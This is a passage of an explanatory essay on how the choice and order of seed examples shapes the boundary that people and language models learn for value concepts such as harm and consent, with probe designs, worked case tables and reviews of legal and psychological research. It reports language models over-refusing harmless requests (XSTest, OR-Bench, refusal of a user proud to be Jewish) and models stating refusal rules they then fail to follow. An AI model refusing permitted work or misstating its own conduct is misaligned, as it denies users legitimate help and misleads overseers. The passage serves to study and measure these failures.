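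A developer can also start from a written list of what is allowed and what isn't. In 2025, Anthropic used such a list to build its constitutional classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. A language model used the list to write the classifiers' training examples. In an automated test, the classifiers reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude from 86% to 4.4% and increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

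Generated examples can therefore teach a useful boundary, at least for content such as instructions for chemical weapons. The permitted entries can serve as contrast cases, as when a recipe for mustard is allowed but a recipe for mustard gas is not. But the results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the boundary depended on the list's contents. To measure that for harm, a developer could have one model generate training sets from two different lists, train a classifier on each set, and compare the classifiers' answers on the same borderline cases.

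Even a few errors in generated data can matter if the other examples are ambiguous, just as a few contrary examples mattered in Baines and colleagues' trading experiments. A thousand generated examples of injury might leave it unclear whether "harm" includes insults, so that a few mislabelled insults determine the answer.

### A judge's first case

Judges in common-law countries also make rules from individual cases, since the reasons they give for deciding one dispute become law for later ones. Lawyers have traditionally thought this an advantage, because a real dispute shows the judge how a rule would work in practice. Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argues that making rules this way can lead to worse ones.

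A good rule has to suit all the cases it will cover, so the judge needs some idea of what they will be like. Schauer draws on psychology to explain why the case in court can be misleading. People tend to overestimate how common something is when an example comes easily to mind. They also adjust too little from an initial example, even if they know about this tendency. The most striking facts of the case then influence which considerations seem relevant to other cases. Judges also want a fair result for the people in front of them, which can push them towards a rule that produces it.

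One of Schauer's examples is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a libel case that the US Supreme Court decided in 1964. The court had almost no experience with libel, and the case involved a powerful Alabama official whose lawsuit threatened the civil rights movement. The court adopted a rule that made it very difficult for public officials to win libel suits. No other country endorsed that rule in the following forty years. Schauer argues that the same judges would almost certainly have chosen a different rule without these facts in front of them, but doesn't argue that the rule was wrong.

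Later cases could correct a bad rule, but precedent makes courts reluctant to change it. People are also less likely to go to court over a question that a rule settles clearly, even if badly, so the rule affects which cases judges see next. The same thing happens when human reviewers check only the messages that a harm classifier flags. If the classifier learned from injuries and misses distress, the reviewers never see the messages about distress that it missed.

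Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepts that the case in court can distort a rule, but thinks ordinary legal practice reduces the danger. Judges who look for precedents and analogies read about other disputes before they settle on a rule, which helps even if the analogies prove little. Sherwin offers no data, and Schauer had already noted that the first case might influence how people see later ones.

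Rachlinski's *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* describes an experiment that gives another reason for doubt. Participants decided whether someone who had posted allegedly defamatory material online should be liable, which depended partly on whether an internet bulletin board is like a newspaper. Those who read good things about the defendant's character were more likely to side with the defendant, and they changed their opinion of the analogy to match. An annotator who sympathises with the prankster might likewise find the towed-car prank more similar to a harmless joke.

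Rachlinski concludes that neither courts nor legislatures make better rules in general. Legislators see more of the trade-offs but can overlook how a law affects individuals, and they too may react to a single shocking event. Schauer also acknowledges that when there is no real case, an imagined example can dominate a rule. Someone who defines harm without choosing any seed examples may therefore still be thinking of a particular one, such as a broken arm.

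### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

McIntosh and Curran ran each program with 50 random sets of correct seeds and ranked terms by how many of the resulting lists included them. Compared with the experts' seeds, this raised the weaker program's precision over 1,000 terms from 66.7% to 78.2%. The stronger program's precision stayed at 78.6%, although it improved over the first 200 terms. Drawing the 50 sets from each program's own earlier output, with a preference for its most reliable terms, helped the stronger program slightly but made the weaker one worse. Using several seed sets therefore helps most when results vary a lot with the seeds and the seeds are reliable.

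They also tested a filter that rejected a new term if it was much closer to the latest five terms on the list than to the first 100. When the stronger program used the filter while building its list, precision for terms 801 to 1,000 rose from 62.0% to 79.3%. Applying the filter to the finished list made almost no difference, because other wrong terms took the places of the many it removed.

This supports correcting generated data before using it to generate more. In the batches of harms above, replacing the one wrong case in the first batch with a correct one would reduce the total errors from 118 to about 92. Checking 20 cases from the last batch instead would correct only four or five. Having people review a few cases can also reduce errors in cases they didn't review. Vyas and Pantel (2009), in *Semi-Automatic Entity Set Refinement*, found that most errors in expanded lists were systematic,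 often because a seed was ambiguous. Their methods used a few errors that people had marked to improve a standard measure of accuracy by 26% to 51%.

A filter based on early examples would be risky for a value concept because it could remove unusual cases that belong. A flower is clearly a mistake in a list of women's names, but a night of worry may be an important addition to a list of injuries. Reviewers should therefore compare unusual cases with the written policy as well as the early examples.

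Parmar and colleagues recommend that annotation instructions give each writer a different random sample from a varied and growing pool of examples, and that researchers look for repeated patterns while the data are still coming in. They didn't test either recommendation. Their survey tested only leaving out the examples, which made the questions more varied. But people writing cases of harm without examples would have to guess what the policy covers.

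Some experimental evidence supports comparing cases side by side. In a study that Rachlinski describes, people awarded higher punitive damages for a fraud than for a physical injury when they saw only one case, but higher damages for the injury when they saw both. A policy team could compare an injury, a fraud and an insult before rating the severity of each. Schauer sensibly suggests waiting for several cases before stating a general rule, but he offers no test of this.

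A team that uses several seed sets for harm should have different people write them without seeing each other's. A single author might leave neglect out of every set, and voting among the sets could not correct the omission. If the sets lead to different answers about the towed-car prank, the team should decide the answer in the policy before generating more cases, because a majority among seed sets doesn't show which answer is right.

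## Testing where the boundary fell, and moving it

The towed-car prank can show that two learners disagree about harm, but a single case can't show how far apart their boundaries are or whether the order of the examples caused the difference. Measuring the distance requires many test cases on both sides of the boundary, and identifying the cause requires comparisons that change only one thing about the examples at a time.

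### Changing the order, then swapping the seeds

Suppose a teacher has 14 labelled cases. They include a severe pair of harms (the broken arm and the burn) and a mild pair (the public insult and the night of worry). The other ten are a mixture of harms and non-harms. To test the effect of order:

1. Shuffle the other ten cases.
2. Put the severe pair in the first two places and the mild pair in the seventh and eighth.
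3. Make a second version in which the two pairs trade places and nothing else changes.
4. Give each version to a new learner, such as a fresh copy of a model or a new group of people, and measure where the boundary falls.
5. Repeat with nine more shuffles.

Both pairs are harms, so the two versions have the same sequence of labels, and a habit of repeating the last label can't explain a difference between the versions. If the boundary is lower with the mild pair first in all ten shuffles, the result is unlikely to be luck, because without a real effect all ten would agree in either direction only about once in 512 tests.

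To test the choice of seeds, the teacher removes one pair and keeps 12 cases. One version has the severe pair and the other has the mild pair in the same places. Any change in the boundary then comes from which seeds the learner saw. But this doesn't show that it mattered that they came first, so the teacher should also make the swap with the pair in the last two places:

primacy = (shift from swapping the first two cases) − (shift from swapping the last two)

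If the swap moves the boundary by 1 point on the severity scale when made at the start and by 0.6 when made at the end, only the 0.4-point difference comes from position. That difference would be zero for a learner that weights all its examples equally. Testing a learner with no examples also helps, because it shows where the learner's existing concept of harm puts the boundary.

A limited search found no published seed-swap test on harm, consent or any other value concept, but that is weak evidence that none exists. *Order Matters* separated order from selection but measured accuracy, not the position of a boundary. Some materials for such a test already exist. For *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), 132 people judged moral scenarios that each had a base version and three variants, and no one saw more than one version of the same scenario. *Is LLM's Moral Decision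 Compositional?* (2026) has 229 acts on a five-step scale from extreme harm to exceptional virtue, and three people independently rated each act. The acts differ in many ways, so they suit a rough survey better than a precise measurement.

### Reading the boundary off a curve

Probe cases are unlabelled cases that a tester uses to find the boundary. The most informative ones vary a single feature in graded steps. In the prank, for example, the friend could panic for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 minutes while the rest of the story stays the same. The tester asks whether each version is harm and fits a curve to the answers:

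Pr(harm | x) = 1 / [1 + exp(−k(x − b))]

Here x is the number of times the duration has doubled from one minute, k is how steeply the answers change, and b is the boundary, where the probability is 50%. The prototype account predicts exactly this curve for cases between the two prototypes, with k equal to twice the sensitivity c.

The percentages below are invented, and each comes from 400 judgements.

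| Minutes of panic | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harm", severe pair first | 3% | 8% | 18% | 38% | 62% | 82% | 92% |
| "Harm", mild pair first | 8% | 18% | 38% | 62% | 82% | 92% | 97% |

The fitted boundaries are 3.5 and 2.5 doublings, or about 11.3 and 5.7 minutes. A tester who used only the 64-minute prank would have found 92% and 97%, and might have concluded that order hardly mattered.

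With 400 independent judgements and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about ±5 points. Near the boundary, doubling the duration changes the rate by about 24 points, so a 5-point error shifts the estimated boundary by about a fifth of a doubling. Fitting all seven probes together reduces this margin to about a tenth of a doubling.

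This works only if the judgements are independent. Asking a model the same question 400 times, with settings that always produce the same answer, gives one judgement. If the 400 are made up of 20 answers to each of 20 versions of the story, and answers to the same version have a correlation of 0.5, they give only as much information as 400 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 38, independent judgements, and the margin grows to 16 points. Adding versions of the story would reduce the margin much more than adding answers to each version.

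Small sets of scenarios can also produce patterns that later disappear. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compared models' moral judgements with their actions. In a pilot with 6 to 12 scenarios of each type, the gap between judgement and action seemed to depend on the type. The pattern did not recur in the main experiment, which had 18 to 41 scenarios of each type. Even the main experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 40 percentage points between types.

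Fine-tuning adds another source of error, because two training runs on the same examples can end with different boundaries. Suppose five runs with the severe pair first put the boundary at 3.1, 3.9, 3.4, 3.8 and 3.3 doublings, and five with the mild pair first put it at 2.2, 2.9, 2.6, 2.1 and 2.7. The averages differ by 1.0, with a margin of error of about 0.5. A developer who did only one run per order could have found a difference anywhere from 0.2 (3.1 against 2.9) to 1.8 (3.9 against 2.1). Asking each model more questions wouldn't help, because it would only measure the same two runs more precisely.

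### Catching a boundary that is too wide

A learner that answers "harm" to everything gets full marks on a test that contains only harms. To catch a boundary that is too wide, a test also needs harmless cases that look harmful. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) did this for language models with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. A safe prompt might ask how to kill a stuck computer program. OR-Bench, from the same year, has a much larger set of automatically generated prompts that seem dangerous but aren't.

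Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models on both benchmarks and two others. These are some of their results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests was almost unrelated to the rate of answering harmful ones (a correlation of −0.03). If the models differed only in where they put the boundary on a shared scale, those that refused fewer harmless requests would answer more harmful ones. Airavata made both errors often. Moving its boundary would reduce one error and increase the other, so to reduce both it would need to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. These were mostly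 small models and none was at the frontier, so the rates are weak evidence about the best current systems.

An average refusal rate can also hide a boundary that is too wide in only one place. On another benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

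Harder prompts produce higher refusal rates. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) reports that four larger models, three of them from 2025, refused between 30% and 100% of a difficult OR-Bench subset. The true rates could be lower, because the scoring counted any answer under 30 characters as a refusal. The paper also gives two different sizes for the subset.

Anyone writing new pairs should make sure that the harmless case isn't too easy to recognize as harmless. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes this problem in a set of 200 pairs. Models almost never refused harmless prompts that stated a protective purpose, such as asking how to prevent an attack, but they refused about 18% to 20% of harmless prompts that shared sensitive words with their harmful counterparts. A good harmless counterpart to the towed-car prank is a man who tells his friend that the car has been towed when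 it really has. The friend panics just as much, but nobody has deceived him.

A model can refuse a request without judging it harmful, so a tester studying the model's concept of harm should also ask it to classify the cases.

### Why a definition is not a test

A model that defines "harm" correctly may still misjudge what counts as harm, so asking it for a definition is much quicker than testing hundreds of probes but can't replace them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were right 94.2% of the time. But when they had to decide whether something was an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o also explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then failed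 to complete a poem that used it.

Those models are old, and none of the concepts was a moral one. Mittal asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini how they would handle requests in 45 categories of harm, including whether they would make exceptions, and then compared their answers with what they did in fresh conversations. Behaviour matched the stated rules on about 25% of the scored items for Llama and 80% for o4-mini, with the other two in between. In most mismatches, the model had said it would always refuse but then complied. DeepSeek, for example, stated an absolute rule against religious proselytising but didn't follow it. Although o4-mini was the most consistent, it gave no testable rule for 29% of the categories.

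A developer who retrains a model also can't check for changes by looking at its definition, because in Baines and colleagues' trading experiments 2% of the examples reversed a model's choices while its stated views barely moved. The definition can still help a tester decide what to probe. If its definition of harm includes distress, for example, the tester can vary the amount of distress to find how much is needed before the model calls something harmful.

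### When the judges' boundary moves

People who judge the probes, or label the cases used to check a model, can change their own boundary as they work. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues had 84 students act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 proposals for scientific studies. Other people had already rated the proposals from clearly ethical to clearly unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

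For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the other half, the share started at a third and fell to about 4% after the first 96 proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, these students rejected more of the ambiguous ones than they had at first. The first group's judgements stayed about the same. For the first 48 and last 48 proposals, Levari and colleagues plotted rejections against the earlier ratings, which gives the same kind of boundary curve as for the prank.

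The effect also appeared with coloured dots. When blue dots became rare, people started calling purple ones blue, even when the researchers had told them to be consistent and offered them money for it. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed.

Feedback seems to matter a great deal. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes classification experiments in which people widened a category after it became rare if they got no feedback, but narrowed it if they did. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, the widening without feedback was too small to be statistically reliable. These later studies did not involve ethics, where someone has to settle the correct answer before anyone can give feedback.

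A moderation team could run into this problem after a new filter removes the most severe messages. If reviewers then begin to flag mild ones, the team might think its revised seed examples have widened the concept. To find out, the team can mix the same check cases into the work at the beginning and the end, and compare the labels. In an experiment, every group of judges should see the same proportion of harms.

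Language models may shift in the opposite direction. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), Llama 3 became more inclined to label sentences as harmful when harmful sentences made up more of the prompt. Giving each probe its own prompt is therefore safer than listing them all in one.

Judges also revise a concept because unfamiliar cases make them think about it. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call this "concept evolution" in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. In a talk on the work, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi (2016) reported that nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times.

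Some of those changes could be carelessness. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. The direction of the changes helps to separate carelessness from a new concept. If someone changes 36 labels, 30 from "not harm" to "harm" and 6 the other way, their boundary has probably moved, but it probably hasn't if the changes split evenly. A test of this kind found a significant shift for six of the nine experts.

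Kulesza and colleagues built a labelling tool that lets people sort cases into groups within the main categories and tag each group. Someone labelling pictures of cats might make separate groups for lions and cat posters, then later move a whole group from "cat" to "not cat". One version also suggested groups and displayed similar items. People revised their labels more often with the tool, but their final labels were more consistent, and they preferred it to ordinary labelling. Someone labelling examples of harm could keep all the frightening pranks together until the team decides how to treat them.

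### Adding contrast cases

Once a developer knows which way the boundary is wrong, they can add examples on the side where the learner makes mistakes, but this can easily move the boundary too far. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted an open model, Qwen3-8B, to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer ordinary political questions. In one version, training on refusals alone raised the refusal rate from 9% to 85% for the harmful political requests, but also from 2% to 74% for XSTest's safe prompts.

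In a separate comparison, they added about 5,000 harmless requests, each on a similar topic to a harmful one. They then tested the model on 1,539 new pairs:

| Model refuses | Without the harmless counterparts | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful requests | 91.88% | 87.72% |

The model wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless requests and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones. If harmless and harmful requests are equally common, the change is worthwhile unless failing to refuse a harmful request is more than about seven times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The experiment covered only political persuasion, with one training run for each version, so the tradeoff could be different for another concept.

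Contrast cases in a prompt are much faster to try, since a developer can add two and rerun the probes the same day. But they take up space in every prompt and affect only models that receive them.

### Mixing old and new examples

Fine-tuning only on the repairs can weaken parts of the concept that they leave out, as happened with the omitted rules of the invented programming language. Mixing in old examples should reduce this risk, but it also makes the change the developer wants harder to achieve.

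Suppose a learner that averages its examples has seen 1,000 harms with an average severity of 8.5, and non-harms at 1, so its boundary is at 4.75. The policy puts the boundary at 3.5, which requires a harm prototype of 6. If the developer keeps all the old harms, it takes 1,250 insults at severity 4 to get there:

(1,000 × 8.5 + 1,250 × 4) / 2,250 = 6

With a random 100 of the old harms, 125 insults are enough, because the ratio of new examples to old ones needs to be five to four. Training on insults alone could move a learner that forgets its old examples to 2.5, well past the target. Real models don't simply average severities, so the developer should treat such a ratio as a first guess, try a few others and measure the boundary after each.

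Keeping more old examples means longer training and more new cases to write, and it can preserve old mistakes. López-Ávila and colleagues used a related safeguard that penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour on harmless requests. If the original model already misjudged some of those requests, the penalty would also help preserve those mistakes.

### Relabelling after the seeds change

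When a team revises its seed examples, its earlier labels may still follow the old concept. Relabelling 10,000 cases at 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours. But if the boundary has moved from 4.75 to 3.5, only the labels of cases between those two points should change. The team could relabel everything from 3 to 5.25, to allow for errors in the severity ratings, and check a random sample of the rest. If the cases are spread evenly from 0 to 10, relabelling would cover 2,250 cases and take about 19 hours, plus the time to check the sample.

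The saving depends on knowing roughly where each case lies, so it won't apply to a change that affects a new kind of case, such as neglect. Groups like those in Kulesza and colleagues' tool would let the team find all the cases of neglect and reconsider them together. If labellers still disagree, the guideline may be at fault. In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) point out that people interpret a concept differently when its guidelines are incomplete, and that screening out poor workers doesn't solve this.

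A language model can relabel the cases much more cheaply, but it may not apply the new concept. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that most model judges kept the same verdict on a large majority of cases after receiving new context. They were more likely to change their verdicts on unfamiliar material. The team should therefore test the model on cases whose labels ought to change under the revised policy, because high agreement with the old labels could mean that the model is still applying the old policy.

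### Checking beyond the repaired cases

Before making any repair, the developer should choose some kinds of case to leave out of the new examples and use for testing. If the repair uses pranks and insults, the test could use false medical news, with the length of the worry varied in the same graded steps. If the boundary for pranks moves from 11 minutes to 6 but the boundary for medical news doesn't move, the learner has probably learned something about pranks rather than about distress.

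Someone who didn't write the repairs should write these probes. *Safety for Whom?* used different original prompts for its test pairs than for its training pairs, but it produced both by the same method, and its check for near-duplicates was unfinished. Its results are therefore better evidence about similar political requests than about other kinds of harm.

The test also needs cases that should stay the same, such as the surgery done with the patient's permission, and enough clearly harmful requests to detect a drop in refusals. With 1,539 harmful requests before and after the repair, the margin of error on the change in the refusal rate is about 2 percentage points, so the 4.16-point drop is clear. With 400, the margin would have been about 4.2 points, and a developer could have dismissed the same drop as noise.

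## Worked example: seed examples for harm and for consent

The two sets of seed examples below illustrate a written guideline that people or a language model would use to label short descriptions of events. Nobody has tested either set, but the seed-swap test would show whether the first four cases have the effects predicted here.

### Three accounts of harm

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. An interest is anything a person has a stake in, such as health, savings or reputation. By this definition, a shop that loses customers to a better rival isn't harmed, because the rival hasn't wronged it. A thief who tries a locked door and gives up has done wrong but hasn't harmed the owner, who is no worse off.

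The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that people perceive harm by comparing an event with a template in which someone intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. The closer the match, the more harmful and immoral the event seems. A man hitting a child fits the template almost perfectly. A chemical leak that slightly raises a city's cancer rate fits it badly because the leak was unintentional and no particular victim can be identified, although it may do far more damage.

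*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) describes how several concepts of harm have widened over time to include new kinds of case (horizontal creep) and milder cases (vertical creep). In the 1970s, "bullying" meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone less powerful. The term now also covers behaviour among adults at work, shunning and online messages, as well as single or unintentional acts.

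The original cases are still the typical ones, according to *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* So the centre of "bullying" has stayed put while its boundary has moved. Examples only of playground gangs would fit both the old concept and the new one.

There is better evidence that harm concepts have expanded to new kinds of cases than to milder ones. A study of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018 found that some harm concepts had broadened. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reports mixed results from research on whether people now use the words "anxiety", "depression", "grief", "stress" and "trauma" in less intense contexts.

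These accounts give different answers about the towed-car prank. Feinberg thought many brief unpleasant feelings too slight to set back anyone's interests, so five minutes of panic probably wouldn't count as harm. The prank fits Schein and Gray's template, though weakly, because one friend deliberately made another suffer. It would also fall under a concept of harm that had crept towards milder cases. To label the prank, a team therefore has to decide what its policy is for, since asking what harm really is won't settle the question.

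A developer's written principles may leave the same question open. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, lists considerations such as how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented to the risk. These help a model compare harms, but they don't settle whether the prank counts as a harm.

### Twelve cases for harm

The illustrative policy follows Feinberg but also counts serious distress, and any serious risk that someone imposes on others without a good reason. It has to mention risk separately because, if nothing goes wrong, it is hard to say whose interests are worse off. These features matter for the policy:

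- what the victim loses, such as health, money, peace of mind or privacy;
- whether someone caused the loss deliberately, carelessly or without fault;
- whether they did something or failed to do something;
- whether the victim had agreed to it;
- whether anyone can identify the victim;
- whether the loss has happened or is only a risk.

An asterisk marks the first four cases a learner would see.

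| | Case | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1* | Two colleagues are boxing at a gym. One says he has had enough, and the other hits him again and breaks his nose. | Harm | It injured him after he had withdrawn his agreement. |
| 2* | An accountant forgets to file a client's tax claim, and the client loses £8,000. | Harm | Her carelessness cost him money. |
| 3* | The accountant files the claim correctly and on time. The tax office rejects it, and the client loses £8,000. | Not harm | He lost as much, but she did nothing wrong. |
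| 4* | A woman shows her sister forged test results, and the sister spends a week believing she has cancer. | Harm | The lie caused serious distress. |
| 5 | The test results are genuine, and the sister is just as frightened. | Not harm | The news was distressing, but it was true and she needed to know it. |
| 6 | The colleague has not asked to stop boxing, and a fair punch breaks his nose. | Not harm | He had agreed to take this risk. |
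| 7 | A factory dumps solvent in a river. More people fall ill downstream, but nobody can tell which of them the solvent affected. | Harm | It made people ill, even if nobody can name them. |
| 8 | The factory cleans its waste water properly. More people fall ill downstream for an unrelated reason. | Not harm | The factory did not cause the illness. |
| 9 | A delivery firm skips the brake checks that almost every other firm does. None of its vans crashes. | Harm | It put people in serious danger to save money. |
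| 10 | A hospital clerk reads a neighbour's medical records out of curiosity. The neighbour never finds out. | Harm | It invaded her privacy, although she did not suffer. |
| 11 | A new bakery opens, and an older one loses half its customers. | Not harm | The loss came from fair competition. |
| 12 | The delivery firm does all the usual checks, but a small risk of brake failure remains. | Not harm | It took reasonable care. |

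The first four cases cover an injury, a loss of money and a week of fear, and they include both deliberate and careless conduct. The accountant who files on time keeps a learner from concluding that every loss is a harm. But all four have an identifiable victim and a loss that has already happened, so a prompt with room for only four would leave out the pollution and dangerous van cases. A team that mainly handles industrial safety should move those cases to the front.

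Most of the non-harms are paired with a harm that differs in one respect. The genuine test results differ from the forged ones only in being true, and the fair punch differs from the unfair one only in that the other man hadn't asked to stop. The bakery example, which has no matching harm, shows that one person can knowingly make another worse off without wronging them, even when nobody has agreed to anything.

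In cases about carelessness, the details a teacher includes can determine the answer. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) describes an experiment by Jaeger in which people judged whether someone had been negligent for not taking a precaution. The average negligence score was about 5 points higher on a 21-point scale when 90% of people took the precaution than when 10% did. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made a difference of only 1.1 points, which could have been chance. Common practice also mattered more than cost to language models' judgments, and it affected their scores about twice as much as it affected people's.

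The case of the unchecked brakes mentions what other firms do because readers might otherwise make their own assumptions and disagree about the label for reasons unrelated to their concepts of harm. A policy that holds firms to a higher standard than common practice would need another case, in which nobody in the industry does the checks and the firm is still at fault.

### If the first four cases were all assaults

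Now suppose the guideline opened with a punch, a stabbing, a scalding and a kick. A team would probably agree within a minute that all four are harm. They also match Schein and Gray's template, so they add little to what a reader would already have pictured.

A learner looking for a rule might conclude that harm means deliberately injuring someone's body. Applied to the twelve cases above, that rule would miss five of the six harms:

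- the forgotten tax claim, which was careless and cost only money;
- the forged test results, which caused fear but no injury;
- the polluted river, where nobody set out to hurt anyone;
- the unchecked brakes, which put people at risk but didn't injure them;
- the medical records, whose owner never suffered.

It would also count the fair punch as harm, because the four assaults don't show that agreement matters. That makes six errors in twelve cases, the same number someone would make by answering "not harm" every time.

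Some of these errors would probably be easier to correct than others. People downstream of the factory get ill, so a learner who compares cases might see a resemblance to the assaults. The accountant's client was neither injured nor attacked, so a learner who looks for a rule could easily dismiss his case as a mistake.

### What makes a yes count as consent

Ethical and legal theories of consent usually require that a person be capable of making the decision, say yes voluntarily and understand what they are authorising, as *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* sets out. Dementia can remove the capacity, a threat makes the yes involuntary, and a lie can prevent the person from understanding.

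*Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) tested whether ordinary people accept all three requirements. In most of the stories, one person would agree only on a certain condition, another lied about meeting it, and the first then agreed. For example, a woman who refused to sleep with married men asked a man whether he was married, and he falsely said no. Survey participants rated how much the person had consented, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very much). The table gives average ratings from several of the studies, most of which had about 50 to 100 people per story.

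| What happened | Consent rating |
|---|---|
| Police lie about what they are searching for | 82 |
| A man lies about being married | 77 |
| A seller lies about termites in a house | 73 |
| A researcher lies about the purpose of a study | 73 |
| A surgeon lies that insurance will pay for an operation | 67 |
| A man lies about having HIV and transmits it | 49 |
| A man threatens to reveal a woman's secret | 31 |
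| A man impersonates his twin brother, the woman's boyfriend | 26 |
| A surgeon performs an operation the patient refused | 8 |

People thought the lies were wrong. They rated the man who lied about his marriage 85 out of 100 for wrongness and 13 for likeability. They thought he had wronged the woman, but that she had still consented.

The woman whose secret was at risk also said yes, but her consent got a much lower rating, even though people in a pilot survey had judged the threat and the lie about marriage equally wrong. So participants probably weren't just reporting that the person said yes. In another study, people gave some moral weight to a yes obtained by deception. A surgeon corrected a patient's bunion while she was under anaesthetic for ankle surgery. People thought he deserved less punishment for operating against her wishes when she had agreed because of a lie about insurance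 (5.0 on a 7-point scale) than when she had refused (6.2).

The twin brother case shows that some lies defeat consent in ordinary judgement. Sommers tested what distinguishes these lies with 604 people and three pairs of stories. In one pair, a man volunteers for a medical demonstration to help students learn. The professor lies either about whether the students will learn anything or about which part of the man's body the examination will involve. People thought the lie about the students mattered more to him, yet they saw less consent when the professor lied about the body part. On this view, a lie defeats consent when it misrepresents what the activity is, regardless of how much the lie matters to the person.

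It is hard to say in advance what belongs to the activity itself. In *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) looked for a measure that didn't already depend on ideas about consent. She compared two tests based on how people describe actions, and found that the "by" test predicted people's judgements of consent but the "basically doing" test did not.

### Capacity without careful thought

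Ordinary judgement also departs from some theories on how well a person must decide for their consent to be valid. In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) compared stories about people who think carefully before saying yes, people who could think carefully but don't, and people who can't. Nobody in the stories lies, so the results are about capacity, not deception. Participants rated how valid the consent was from 1 to 7.

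| Study | Could decide well, and did | Could, but didn't | Couldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, sex and police searches (364 people) | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| Surgery, with four kinds of poor decision (384 people) | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |
| Selling a bracelet while in hospital (153 people) | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |

In the first two studies, carelessness made no reliable difference to how valid the consent was, even when the patient said yes on impulse, under peer pressure or because of a superstition, and the surgery was the wrong choice for him. Some philosophical theories would reject consent like this, because they require the decision itself to be rational or to reflect the person's values.

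The bracelet study's results were less clear. Participants rated the careless owner's consent lower than the careful owner's, though still above the midpoint of 4. But they also thought she was less capable, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers excluded 150 of the 303 people they recruited, mostly for failing simple checks on what they had read.

In the right-hand column, the average consent ratings in the first two studies stayed above the midpoint even for people who couldn't make the decision, so those stories would be poor seed examples of a clear absence of consent. The average was well below the midpoint for the owner of the bracelet, who was on medication so strong that she couldn't think the decision through. A teacher who wants people to agree that capacity is missing should describe an equally concrete impairment.

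### Ten cases for consent, labelled twice

The features that matter for consent include capacity, understanding, freedom from pressure, whether the person said yes, and whether what happened is what they agreed to. The table gives each case two labels. One follows the majority or average judgement in the studies above, where those studies used a similar story, and the other follows the theory that capacity, information and voluntariness are all necessary for consent. Asterisks again mark the first four cases.

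| | Case | Ordinary judgement | Theory | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1* | A patient understands the risks of a knee operation and says yes. | Consent | Consent | She understood and chose freely. |
| 2* | Strong medication stops the patient from following the explanation, and she says yes. | Not consent | Not consent | She couldn't weigh the decision. |
| 3* | A manager threatens to reveal a clerk's secret unless she lends him her car. She says yes. | Not consent | Not consent | The threat left her no reasonable choice. |
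| 4* | The patient says yes only because the surgeon lies that her insurance will pay. | Consent | Not consent | Ordinary: she chose the operation herself. Theory: her choice depended on a lie. |
| 5 | The manager asks to borrow the car, and the clerk knows she can refuse. She says yes. | Consent | Consent | Nobody put pressure on her. |
| 6 | The patient agrees to a knee operation, but the surgeon has secretly planned to operate on her hip and does so. | Not consent | Not consent | She never agreed to a hip operation. |
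| 7 | The surgeon tells the patient truthfully that her insurance won't pay. She says yes anyway. | Consent | Consent | She knew the cost. |
| 8 | The patient understands the risks but says yes on impulse. | Consent | Disputed | She could have thought it over, and theories disagree about whether she had to. |
| 9 | The patient refuses the knee operation, and the surgeon performs it while she is under anaesthetic for another one. | Not consent | Not consent | She said no. |
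| 10 | A seller lies that a house has no termites, and a couple buys it. | Consent | Not consent | Ordinary: they chose the house. Theory: they relied on the lie. |

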